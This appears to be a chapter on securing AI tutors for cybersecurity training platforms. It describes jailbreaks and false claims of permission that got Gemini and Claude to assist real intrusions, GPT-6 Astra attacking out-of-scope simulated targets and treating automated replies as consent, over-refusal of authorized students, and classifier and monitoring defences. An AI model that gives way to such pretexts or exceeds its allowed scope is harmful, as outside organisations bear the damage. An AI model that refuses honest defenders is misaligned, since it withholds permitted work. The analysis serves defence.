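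A learner can't alter a hosted tutor in this way, but attacks developed on open-weight models can still succeed against it, because an input that works on one model sometimes works on another. A guest on the CyberScoop podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) described jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that transferred directly to frontier systems. The risk is probably greater if the platform builds its tutor on an open-weight model, since an attacker could download the same model and experiment on it without the platform noticing.

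Hosted models have become harder to jailbreak, though unevenly. By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. In two tests six months apart, the expert effort needed rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, but both tests concerned biological misuse, which developers defend against especially heavily. The institute often found jailbreaks much more easily in other subjects. It notes that misuse is easier to block where there are few legitimate uses; cybersecurity has many. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that attackers still succeed at a high rate despite developers' progress.

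A platform can learn little from general safety scores about how its own tutor would handle manipulation. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that tests whether models keep refusing harmful requests, including ones about offensive hacking, under common adversarial techniques. The index's first version deliberately covers only requests with no legitimate use, but a tutor's hardest decisions concern requests that are fine in a lab and harmful elsewhere.

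The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, has proposed a scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks by their severity and by how easily people can find and use them. The most important component, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026), is how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do with existing tools. Tricking a tutor into revealing a flag or repeating a textbook attack would presumably score zero here. The Forum says a zero doesn't make a jailbreak harmless, and leaves such cases to ordinary measures, including the platform's own policies.

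## Claims of permission that an assistant cannot check

Many learners tell a security tutor that they are students, CTF players or authorized testers, and on a training platform most of them are probably telling the truth. Attackers make the same claims to general-purpose assistants. These pretexts resemble ordinary use of a training platform more than any other class of manipulation does.

### Attackers who posed as players, students and testers

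Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes a group, which Google links to China, that asked Google's Gemini model to find weaknesses on a compromised system. Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. The group then posed as a participant in a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, and Gemini gave it information that could help exploit the system.

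Joyce (2025) reports in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that the group kept using the story for several weeks to support phishing, exploitation and the development of web shells, which are scripts hidden on a web server that let an intruder control it remotely. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind the activity and used what it learned to strengthen Gemini and the classifiers around it. Google also acknowledged that the same questions would have been benign coming from a real CTF player.

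The same report describes TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian state-sponsored group also known as Muddy Water. When Gemini's safeguards interrupted the group's research for its own malware, the group claimed variously to be a student finishing a university project or to be writing a paper or an article on cybersecurity. Google Threat Intelligence Group doesn't specify how much help each story obtained. The group exposed itself by asking Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key. Google could use these details to disrupt the wider campaign, and did, without checking whether anyone involved was a university student.

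People falsely claiming to be security testers have done more damage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the full account of GTG-1002, which Linder and colleagues cite as an example of an attack divided into small requests. The operators, whom Anthropic describes as a Chinese state-sponsored group, told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was taking part in defensive testing. They had built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to split each intrusion into technical tasks such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. The operators' cover story explained why someone would want these tasks done, and splitting up the intrusion hid most of the evidence that might have contradicted that story.

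The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The company says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began prototyping a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

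Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes a similar case, in which APT31, another group linked to China, posed as a security researcher trying out a new tool. The group told Gemini to analyze the results of attack tests against specific US targets and plan further tests. A real penetration tester's questions would also include a client's name and test results, and Google says the case blurs the line between a routine assessment and hostile reconnaissance. Google disabled the group's assets.

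The May 2026 issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes how a group called UNC2814 invented a security audit and gave Gemini the role of a senior auditor to look for flaws in router software. Six months earlier, Google had described strengthening Gemini against such stories. The case suggests that attackers still thought the approach was worth trying, but it doesn't prove that the earlier repairs failed, because Google doesn't report how many of the group's requests succeeded.

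In the largest theft in these reports, the attacker claimed to be working on bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders to find and report flaws. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, investigated the break-in, which affected several Mexican government bodies from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government Records* reports Gambit's finding that the attacker got past Claude's safeguards by framing every request as legitimate bug bounty work. Security writer Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a news report that Claude first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks.

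Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico* reports that Anthropic investigated, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. OpenAI said in a statement carried by Claims Journal (2026) that the attacker had also tried its models, that the models had refused, and that it had banned the accounts too. The Expert Insights headline nevertheless names both ChatGPT and Claude as tools used in the theft.

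These reports don't measure how often a false claim works. Companies can describe only the accounts that someone caught, and they choose the striking ones. Several attackers tried something else after the assistant refused, so the reports show what a determined person can get after repeated attempts, which is much more than an average first request would get. All of the attackers used general-purpose assistants, where CTF players are one kind of user among many.

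### Honest defenders who were refused

The opposite mistake, refusing someone who has permission, is harder to see because a student who gets a refusal seldom appears in a threat report. Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that tests and supplies data for AI models, tried to measure it in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026). They analyzed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which teams of students defend working computer systems against attacks by professional testers. Every request therefore came from someone with permission, and an ideal assistant would have refused very few.

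The study covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which refused 12.2% of the requests overall. The rate ranged from 6.6% for Llama to 19.5% for Claude. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained at least one of eleven offensive terms, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of those that contained none. Students who needed these terms were often doing essential defensive work. The refusal rate was 34.3% for questions about analyzing malware and 43.8% for questions about hardening a system, which means changing its settings to make it more difficult to attack.

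The models refused more often when a request included a statement of permission. They refused 28.7% of requests that had an offensive term but no sign of authorization, and 50.0% of those in which the student also mentioned the competition, the defending team or some other sign of authorization. Across all requests, including those with no offensive term, the refusal rate was 21.8% with such a statement and 11.6% without one.

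Campbell and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Justifying a request may make it look more dangerous by implying that it needs justification. Or developers may have trained their models on so many jailbreaks with false claims of permission that the models now treat the claim itself as a sign of a jailbreak. The Google and Anthropic cases show why a developer might train a model this way.

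The 50% figure is weak evidence because it is apparently based on only ten requests. The paper doesn't give this number, but it follows from the other percentages if they all refer to the full set of 2,390. On that assumption, 118 requests had an offensive term, only ten of those also had a sign of authorization, and the models refused five of the ten. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 20% and 80%. The comparison across all requests is more reliable because it is based on more than a hundred statements of permission.

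The method also overcounts refusals, because software labelled an answer a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list. Three of the researchers checked a sample of 200 answers by hand and judged 35% to be refusals, while the software had labelled 50%. The researchers therefore call their rates upper bounds but say the patterns still hold. That is less certain than they suggest, because the list includes warnings that something is "potentially malicious" or could be misused. A helpful answer about a suspicious file is much more likely to contain such a phrase than an answer about reading logs, so some of the difference between the two kinds of request may come from the software.

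Its test for authorization was just as rough. One of the words it counted as a claim of permission was "defender", so it would have counted a student asking how to configure Microsoft's Defender antivirus program.

A further test comes closer to showing cause and effect. The researchers had a language model rewrite requests to remove the signs of authorization while keeping the technical content, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But a model can give different answers to identical text, so some refused requests would have succeeded if sent again unchanged. The paper describes no comparison with unchanged requests sent a second time.

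All three models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them several times. The assistants that learners use now may refuse more or less often, so the percentages can't be applied to them. The study does show that the models sometimes refused honest users who had permission, and that mentioning the permission didn't reliably help.

The study is compatible with Google's case, in which a claim about a CTF turned a refusal into help, even though the two appear to conflict. If a model responds erratically to such claims, an attacker with weeks to spare can try several stories and keep the one that works. A student defending a server during a competition has less time to experiment and may give up on the assistant, so the unreliability hinders honest users more than patient attackers.

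### How much a claim should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much an assistant should make of a claim. In terms of odds, it says:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(claim | attacker) ÷ P(claim | honest user)

The prior odds are the number of attackers per honest user before anyone claims anything. P(claim | attacker) is the share of attackers who make the claim, and P(claim | honest user) is the share of honest users who make it. The posterior odds are the number of attackers per honest user among those who make the claim.

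Suppose, using invented figures, that there is one attacker for every 999 honest users, and that 90% of attackers claim to have permission, while half of honest users do, since many see no reason to mention it. Attackers are then 1.8 times as likely as honest users to claim permission (0.9 ÷ 0.5), so the claim raises the odds that a user is an attacker from 1:999 to about 1:555.

Now suppose the platform's own records show whether a user has a lab session open. If all honest users have one but only 5% of attackers do, the ratio is 0.05, and the odds fall to 1 to 19,980. The table applies the same figures to 100,000 users.

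| Evidence | Attackers | Honest users | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99,900 | 1 to 999 |
| The user claims permission | 90 | 49,950 | 1 to 555 |
| The user makes no such claim | 10 | 49,950 | 1 to 4,995 |
| The platform's records show an open lab session | 5 | 99,900 | 1 to 19,980 |

In this example, a user who claims permission is slightly more likely to be an attacker, because attackers have more reason than honest users to make the claim. A model trained to be wary of such claims would be right to treat them as a sign of risk, but it would give them far too much weight if it refused, since it would turn away 555 honest users for every attacker.

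Whether to answer depends on the likely harm and benefit as well as the odds that the user is an attacker. If there is one attacker for every 555 honest users, refusing everyone who makes the claim is worthwhile only if helping the attacker does more harm than helping the honest users does good. That is very unlikely for a textbook explanation of a flaw, since the attacker could read the textbook, but it may well be true for a finished exploit against software that thousands of companies have not yet patched.

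The prior odds also depend on the request. When people ask for help with a system that someone has already broken into, far more than one in a thousand may be attackers, although defenders cleaning up after an intrusion ask for such help too. If there were one attacker for every nine honest users, the claim would raise the odds of an attacker to 1 to 5, and an open lab session would lower them to 1 to 180. The session would still be reassuring, but much less so, and an assistant that gave dangerous help at those odds would soon give some to an attacker.

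A claim of permission is evidence that a user is honest only if honest users make it more often than attackers do. Nothing maintains that difference, because anyone can type the claim. Once attackers learn that an assistant gives more help to CTF players, they will all claim to be CTF players. Honest users may start doing the same, and if everyone makes the claim, both groups make it equally often and it carries no information.

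A true claim can still help the assistant explain the right flaw at the right level. The platform can let a learner's claim shape the explanation without unlocking anything the assistant would otherwise withhold.

### Facts that the platform can supply

A training platform's record of which lab a learner has open is better evidence of permission than the learner's own claim, because she can't change the record by typing in the chat. Campbell (2026) similarly argues in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* that authorization should be a signal in the system rather than a statement in the prompt.

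Platforms differ in how much of this information reaches the assistant. Skillable's Mentor receives it automatically, while OffSec's KAI has to rely mostly on what the learner tells it. The two assistants therefore have very different grounds for answering the same question, even when both learners are honest.

If the platform merely adds a line to the prompt saying that the learner has permission, she may be able to imitate it. Campbell and colleagues also warn that an agent whose system prompt describes it as authorized might refuse more often, though they tested only statements by users. It is safer for ordinary software to check the record and then decide what to send. For example, the server could send course notes and hints only for the open lab, whatever the learner says about herself.

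The 5% in the example is an assumption that favors the platform, because many services let anyone register and start a practice machine, some for free. If attackers learned that an open session made the assistant more forthcoming, all of them could open one. Having a session would then no longer help distinguish attackers from other users, and the odds would return to 1 to 999.

It is still good evidence about the target, as long as the help stays tied to that lab. An attacker who starts a lab machine and asks how to break into it has permission to do so. She may learn something she can use elsewhere, as any student may, but the assistant has not worked on anyone else's system for her.

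The absence of a session is weaker evidence than the example implies. The example assumes that every honest user has a session open, so everyone without one is an attacker. In practice, some honest learners have none, for instance because their lab has timed out. If 10% of honest users had no session open, the group without one would contain 95 attackers and 9,990 honest users, or about 105 honest users for each attacker, so a missing session would not justify accusing someone.

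Facts about a person's background help less in establishing permission than facts about her target. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a group in Hunan, China, that it calls GTG-10007. Its operators targeted about fifty organizations, stole student data from an education company and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates in computing and communication engineering, and one had applied for a job in offensive security. Anthropic doesn't say that they used their studies as an excuse. If they had, a university could have confirmed that they were students, but not that the organizations had agreed to an attack.

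The same report describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of his victims. If that is true, he did take part in their bounty programmes. Most such programmes publish rules about which systems outsiders may test and how, and stealing data for ransom breaks any of them. Proof that someone takes part in a bounty programme therefore does not show that a particular request falls within its rules.

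Someone other than the owner may be using a verified account. Anthropic found that criminals steal the keys that customers' software uses to reach its models, partly because the activity then appears to come from the rightful owner. One activist ran a month-long campaign against European political organizations entirely on stolen keys. A separate group ran software that created accounts on financial and shopping sites, passed the automated identity checks and stored the results for later. Training accounts are probably less attractive to thieves, but if a learner reuses a password, someone else could still use her account to ask questions.

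A learner's claim adds little when it matches the platform's records. If she says she is working on a certain lab and her session shows that lab, the platform has learned almost nothing new, since anyone with the session open could say the same. A mismatch is more informative. If she says she is attacking her practice machine but the record shows she closed it last week, the assistant has good reason to ask which machine she means, although there may be an innocent explanation, such as finishing her notes late.

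### When a verified learner asks about an outside target

Suppose a learner has been working on a web server lab for an hour, and the platform's records confirm it. She then names a real company and asks how to exploit the same flaw on its server. The session shows that she is a customer with permission to attack the lab server, but the platform has no record of what the owner of the company's server has agreed to.

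She may work for the company's security team, have a signed contract to test the server, or be reading about the company in the news and wondering how the attack worked. She may also be planning a break-in. The hour of honest study does little to show which of these is true.

A platform could ask for proof of permission, but the proof is hard to check automatically. A letter of authorization is easy to forge, and someone would have to confirm that it came from the owner and covers the test, as the rules on authorization require. A platform could also have the user place a file on the site, as many web services do. This proves only that the user can control the server, so a design agency that maintains the site for a client could pass the check. An intruder who had already broken in could pass it too, and the China-linked group in Google's first case was asking about a compromised system.

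Sometimes the assistant can't even tell whether the target is outside the lab. A learner may paste in scan output and say it came from her practice machine. Practice machines often have the same kind of private network addresses that companies use internally, so the address may not show whether she is telling the truth. The platform could compare the list of open services with the machine it assigned. This would catch careless lies, but it would also flag some honest learners, such as one who changed the machine's configuration during the exercise.

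A training platform can avoid most of these judgments by treating all outside targets alike. The assistant can explain the flaw and how to repair it, as the course does, and decline to plan or carry out anything against the named server, whoever is asking. The authorized tester loses little, since several platforms already prohibit using their services for paid work. A general-purpose assistant cannot easily apply the same rule, because its users ask mostly about outside systems. Its developer has to choose between relying on unverified claims, refusing many honest professionals, and checking identities through a separate verified-access programme.

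This policy can't stop a learner who asks about the lab without mentioning the company, then tries the technique on the company's server.

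## Guardrails and what they can prevent

A guardrail is any technical measure that limits what an AI assistant says or does. Ordinary software enforces the most dependable guardrails, so they work even when a learner has fooled the model. The others depend on the model, or a second model monitoring it, to judge a request correctly. Platforms need both kinds, since software can keep a flag secret but can't remove the hacking knowledge the model gained in training.

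### Keeping secrets away from the model

An assistant can't reveal something it never received. Students on a computer security course at the University of California, Berkeley, work through an example in CS161's *Discussion 14* (2026). A course-help bot has two tools, one that searches the lecture notes and one that reads the answer key. Only staff should use the second, but the app offers both tools in every student's session and relies on the prompt to tell the model not to open the key. The students must decide which of five changes would guarantee that no student session ever obtains the key, even after a successful jailbreak or prompt injection:

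- never putting the key in the model's prompt, its retrieved notes or the output of its tools
- training the model to refuse requests for the key
- adding a classifier that blocks suspected jailbreaks
- strengthening the system prompt and lowering the temperature (a setting that controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words)
- checking authorization outside the model, so that the server blocks the staff tool in student sessions

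Only the first and last changes are correct. CS161 calls them systems-level defenses because they don't depend on the model's behavior. If the key never reaches the model, a jailbreak can't extract it. If the server checks authorization, a jailbroken model can still call the staff tool, but the call fails. The other three changes may help a lot in practice, but they only make a leak less likely.

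The server check works only if the server identifies the student from her login. If the server relied on the model for this information, a student could give the model a false identity, and the model would pass it to the server.

Flags are easy to withhold from the tutor. A flag is usually a random string, so a model that has never received it can't work it out, and the tutor doesn't need it because the platform checks flags through its own submission form. Withholding the lab author's solution is harder, because without it the tutor may misjudge whether a learner is on the right track and send her down a dead end. As a compromise, the software can give the tutor the solution one step at a time as she progresses, so that a jailbreak reveals only the next step.

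Even then, a strong model can often work out how to break into a beginner's practice machine from a scan result alone, and its training data may include published solutions to retired labs. The platform can keep the tutor from leaking the flag, but it can't guarantee that the tutor won't explain how to get it. If the target is a real company's server, the platform has no secret to withhold.

### Permissions that the model can't change

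An agent needs limits on its actions as well as on its information. If a lab's network has no route to the internet, a command aimed at a stranger's server fails, no matter what the model was told about who owns it.

Limits written into the prompt are less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would stay within the scope of a security test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the whole environment was simulated and that the classifiers that normally block such attacks were switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they use, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. When AISI rewrote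 the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets.

AISI cautions that the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. But nobody had manipulated it, so a platform building a lab agent on a similar model would be unwise to rely on the prompt alone to enforce the boundary.

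Isolation can fail too, so someone has to check that it is in place. Help Net Security also reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organizations during Anthropic's security evaluations, because a misconfiguration had left a testing environment connected to the open internet.

Platforms can also limit an agent's tools. Before the Mentor first replies, Skillable may ask the learner to allow or decline four capabilities: reading information about the lab, taking screenshots, taking actions in the lab, and consulting anonymized records of past learners' problems. The last is off by default. Her choices last for the session, and she can change them by refreshing the lab. Even if she allows actions, each command runs only when she clicks its button.

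The confirmation button protects learners from the Mentor's mistakes and is most useful against planted instructions. If a hostile log file leads the Mentor to propose a command that would delete a learner's work, the command won't run until she clicks the button, and she may notice the problem first. The button doesn't stop a learner who has manipulated the Mentor, because she wants the command to run and could have typed it into the console herself. Protecting outsiders from that learner depends on the lab's isolation.

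An approval step also needs a person to make the decision. In AISI's simulation, according to Help Net Security, GPT-6 Astra frequently sought approval before it attacked, but an automated reply left the decision to the model. The model sometimes treated that reply as consent, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written it. The Mentor's button avoids this problem because the software waits for a click instead of sending the model a reply it could misread.

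### System prompts and the ranking of instructions

Software can enforce a limit only if someone can state it precisely. "Students can't open this file" is precise enough, but "give a hint before the solution" requires a judgment about how much each hint gives away. Platforms put limits that require judgment in the system prompt. The prompt takes little work to write, is quick to change, and is usually enough for learners who aren't trying to get around it.

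A learner trying to get around the guardrails can write her own instructions, so developers train models to rank instructions by source. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), a test of this ranking, treats jailbreaks, prompt extraction and prompt injection as the same kind of failure when they make a model violate a higher-ranked instruction.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI ranks instructions. Those from OpenAI itself come first, followed by the application developer's, the user's, and finally any text returned by a tool. A training platform would normally write its standing instructions at the developer's level.

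The rule for conflicts has a simple mathematical form. Let B₀ be the set of all possible answers, and let Cᵢ be the answers that satisfy the instructions at level i, counting down from the top. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one answer is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Each level's instructions narrow the set of acceptable answers unless they would leave none. Suppose a platform tells its tutor to give only hints. If a learner asks for a reply in Portuguese, the tutor can satisfy both instructions by giving a hint in Portuguese. If she asks for the flag, no answer satisfies both, so the tutor should ignore her instruction.

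To train a model to follow this rule, Guo and colleagues had a second model write messages designed to make the first break the higher-ranked instruction. The second model tried each message on the model in training and revised it based on the result. A short program graded the answers, which avoided errors a language-model judge might have made. The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its success rate against people who adapted their attacks as they went rose from 63.8% to 88.2%.

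OpenAI's internal Tutor Jailbreak test closely resembles the problem a training platform faces. The prompt contains the secret answer to a maths question, the user tries to extract it, and the model passes if it gives only hints. The trained model passed 99% of the time, up from 96% or 97% depending on the level at which the secret appeared. But if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a learner who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting the answer, and could then post it for everyone else. Platforms should therefore keep the answer out of the prompt when they can.

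Models trained this way can also learn to refuse too much, for instance by rejecting any message that mentions a password. To counter this, Guo and colleagues added harmless requests that looked forbidden to the training and penalized the model for refusing them. The model then handled 100% of similar requests correctly, up from 79%, but its score on another test of over-refusal fell from 91% to 90%. The general quality of its answers also fell slightly. They beat those of an older OpenAI model in 66% of comparisons, down from 71% before the training.

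The ranking is a learned tendency. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models internally giving more weight to a user's request than to the system instruction that should override it. Even a perfectly trained model would have trouble with pretexts, because the ranking settles conflicts between instructions, and a false claim may not conflict with any of them. If the platform tells the model to help only with the assigned lab, and a learner falsely says that a company's server is her lab machine, the model can obey the platform's instruction exactly and still help her attack the company.

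### Refusal training

Developers also train models to refuse some requests whatever the platform's prompt says. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those for help stealing credentials. A platform that rents a model gets this protection automatically but can't adjust it. The training covers only what the developer considers dangerous, and no developer trains a model to protect a particular lab's flag.

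Refusal training stops many people who ask plainly and give up at the first refusal, but it is much less effective against a determined attacker. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, et al., 2025) reports an Anthropic test in which a model without additional safeguards refused only 14% of a set of jailbreak attempts. The attempts sought information about chemical weapons and were designed to get past refusals, so the figure is weak evidence of how the model handled ordinary misuse.

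### Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier is a separate model that labels a request or an answer as allowed or not. Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers from a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to permit and to block. For chemical weapons, permitted content includes explaining high-school chemistry, and blocked content includes purifying restricted chemicals. A language model generated example requests and answers for each category, and the researchers added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak methods to make the training data more varied.

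One classifier checks the request. Another checks the answer as the model generates it, estimates after each fragment whether the complete answer will be harmful, and can stop it partway through. With both in place, the system refused over 95% of the jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. It also refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic to Claude and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

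The best-known result in the same paper comes from an earlier prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model, although some participants extracted harmful information. But the prototype refused far more legitimate requests than the later version. Anthropic tested the later version, which has the 0.38% refusal figure, only with automated attacks, so the paper doesn't show that one system both resisted human attackers this well and rarely refused legitimate requests.

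One apparently successful attack on the prototype was the result of a software error. The classifier had flagged the harmful answer, but the code around it didn't stop the answer immediately and sent up to 128 more fragments of text to the user.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes three changes to the 2025 design. Attackers could get past that design with requests or answers that looked harmless separately, so the new "exchange classifier" checks each answer together with the request. The paper then adds a first stage that uses little compute to check every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more. Finally, it replaces the first stage with a probe, a very small classifier that uses the main model's internal calculations as the model writes. The probe needs almost no extra compute because the model has already done those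 calculations.

The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Computing overhead (2025 design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rebuilt version of the 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
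| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about a fortieth of the computing that the exchange classifier alone needs. The drop in refusals is smaller than Cunningham and colleagues' comparison suggests. They compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the 2025 design had a rate of only 0.073%.

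The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The same number of attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities at the older design's rate, so finding only one could partly be luck. Experts working outside the bounty programme, with automated tools and considerable effort, found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version.

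None of these figures apply to a security tutor. The classifiers looked for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which very few of Claude's users ask about, so it was comparatively easy to keep false alarms low. On a training platform, half the questions might be about breaking into something. The method transfers better than the figures do. A platform could write its own constitution that permits hints for the open lab and forbids flags or exploits for outside systems. But it could not add a probe to a model it rents, because it has no access to the model's internal calculations.

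### When two filters are better than one

Anthropic describes its classifiers as layers in a "swiss cheese" model, in which every slice has holes but the holes rarely line up. Suppose one filter misses 10% of attacks and another misses 20%. If their errors are independent, together they miss 2% of attacks (0.10 × 0.20).

If the filters tend to make the same mistakes, more attacks get through. In the extreme case, the second filter misses all 100 attacks that the first one missed, so the combined miss rate is 10% and the second filter adds no protection. Two classifiers trained on the same examples may well have a combined miss rate closer to 10% than to 2%.

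Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence of this overlap. Their two ordinary classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with the larger classifier's. Pairing the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing the two classifiers. The probe had learned from the same kind of data, but it read the model's internal calculations instead of the text, so it tended to make different mistakes.

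Independence is even harder to achieve against an attacker, because she keeps searching for an attack that gets past both filters and can reuse it once she finds it. That is a good reason to combine measures that fail for unrelated reasons. For example, a disguised request might get past both classifiers, but it won't open a route out of an isolated network.

The 2% figure also assumes that either filter can block an attack alone. In a two-stage design, the second filter checks only what the first flags. If both must recognize an attack to block it, the same two filters would miss 28% of attacks (1 − 0.90 × 0.80), assuming independent errors. The first stage therefore has to be very sensitive. Anthropic's probe sent about 5.5% of all traffic to the second stage, although the whole system refused only 0.05%.

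### What false alarms cost

Filters also block some honest questions. A filter with a 1% false-alarm rate blocks about 1,000 of every 100,000 honest questions learners ask. Adding a second filter with the same rate could raise that number to 2,000 if either filter can block a question. More layers therefore stop more attacks but also refuse more honest questions, unless the platform makes each layer less sensitive.

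A platform would be wrong to treat each block as proof of misconduct. Suppose 100 manipulative messages arrive alongside those 100,000 honest questions, and the filters block 98 of the manipulative messages and 1,000 of the honest questions. Only about 9% of the 1,098 blocked messages would be manipulative, so if the platform automatically warned everyone it blocked, most warnings would go to honest learners.

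The false alarms would probably fall most often on people doing security work that sounds offensive, as the refusals did in the *Defensive Refusal Bias* study. The filter might block a learner studying malware several times in an evening and never block one studying firewalls.

The best way to reduce the damage is to make false alarms less disruptive for the learner. The tutor could point her to the relevant course page or ask which machine she means, instead of refusing outright. A platform can use a sensitive filter if its only effect is a smaller hint.

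### Monitoring accounts

Classifiers like Anthropic's judge one exchange at a time, so a platform also needs to watch what an account does over days or weeks. This monitoring is the main technical defense against divided attacks and automated searches. Skillable also sets usage limits for each session with the Mentor.

Monitoring usually catches misuse after the assistant has answered. It can't undo an answer the learner has already read, but it can lead the company to close her account before she gets the rest of the guidance.

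The training platform is often better placed to monitor learners than the model developer. The developer may see thousands of learners as a single customer, and it can't tell their questions apart unless the platform passes on an identifier for each learner. The platform knows which account sent each question and which lab was open, but it seldom has the developer's experience of tracking attackers.

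Good monitoring requires the company to keep conversations, which learners may not like. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives approved security professionals wider access to Claude. Most participants must let Anthropic retain their data, and by default people review automated safety flags. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that sells access to Claude, doesn't yet support that review, so most of its customers can't join the program through Bedrock.

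### Verified access for security professionals

OpenAI and Anthropic now relax some safeguards for people whose identity and work they have checked. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do toward verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. If honest professionals have another way to get help, a developer can make the public version stricter with less disruption to their work.

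OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. In April, it added more tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse legitimate security work less often. The programme is now part of a larger one called Daybreak. According to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, the Blue tier offers general models adapted for defense, and the Red tier offers specially trained models for tasks such as checking whether an exploit works.

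The gap between the tiers can be very large. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports OpenAI's figures for how often its models complied with a set of defenders' requests: 1.5% for the ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.0% with Blue access and 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber in the Red tier. TechRadar couldn't verify the figures. OpenAI recommends Blue for most defenders, so the requests were presumably high-risk rather than typical of everyday work.

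OpenAI has applied the same approach to GPT-6 Astra. Before the model's release, Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get its most advanced security capabilities. The public version declines advanced offensive work such as writing proof-of-concept exploits, according to *GPT-6 Astra Scored 100% on an AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Goryachev, 2026). These refusals block access to substantial offensive capability. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that in a later AISI test without the public guardrails, the successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a realistic simulated company network in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168 per run.

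Anthropic's programme has three tiers:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Organizations only, up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access | Authorized testing of critical infrastructure | Organizations only, up to 25 users |

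An individual applicant must show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks for evidence such as accreditation or the testers' professional certifications. In-house teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and Anthropic relies on their word for individual tests. Some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, are forbidden in every tier. Approved users may still be refused by mistake.

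This system is awkward for learners. One certification Anthropic accepts is OSCP, which OffSec awards to people who pass the exam for its PEN-200 course. Someone studying for OSCP needs help with exploits to earn the certification but doesn't have it yet. They could apply for Defense Access as an individual if their work qualifies, but penetration testing and exploit development belong to the tier above that.

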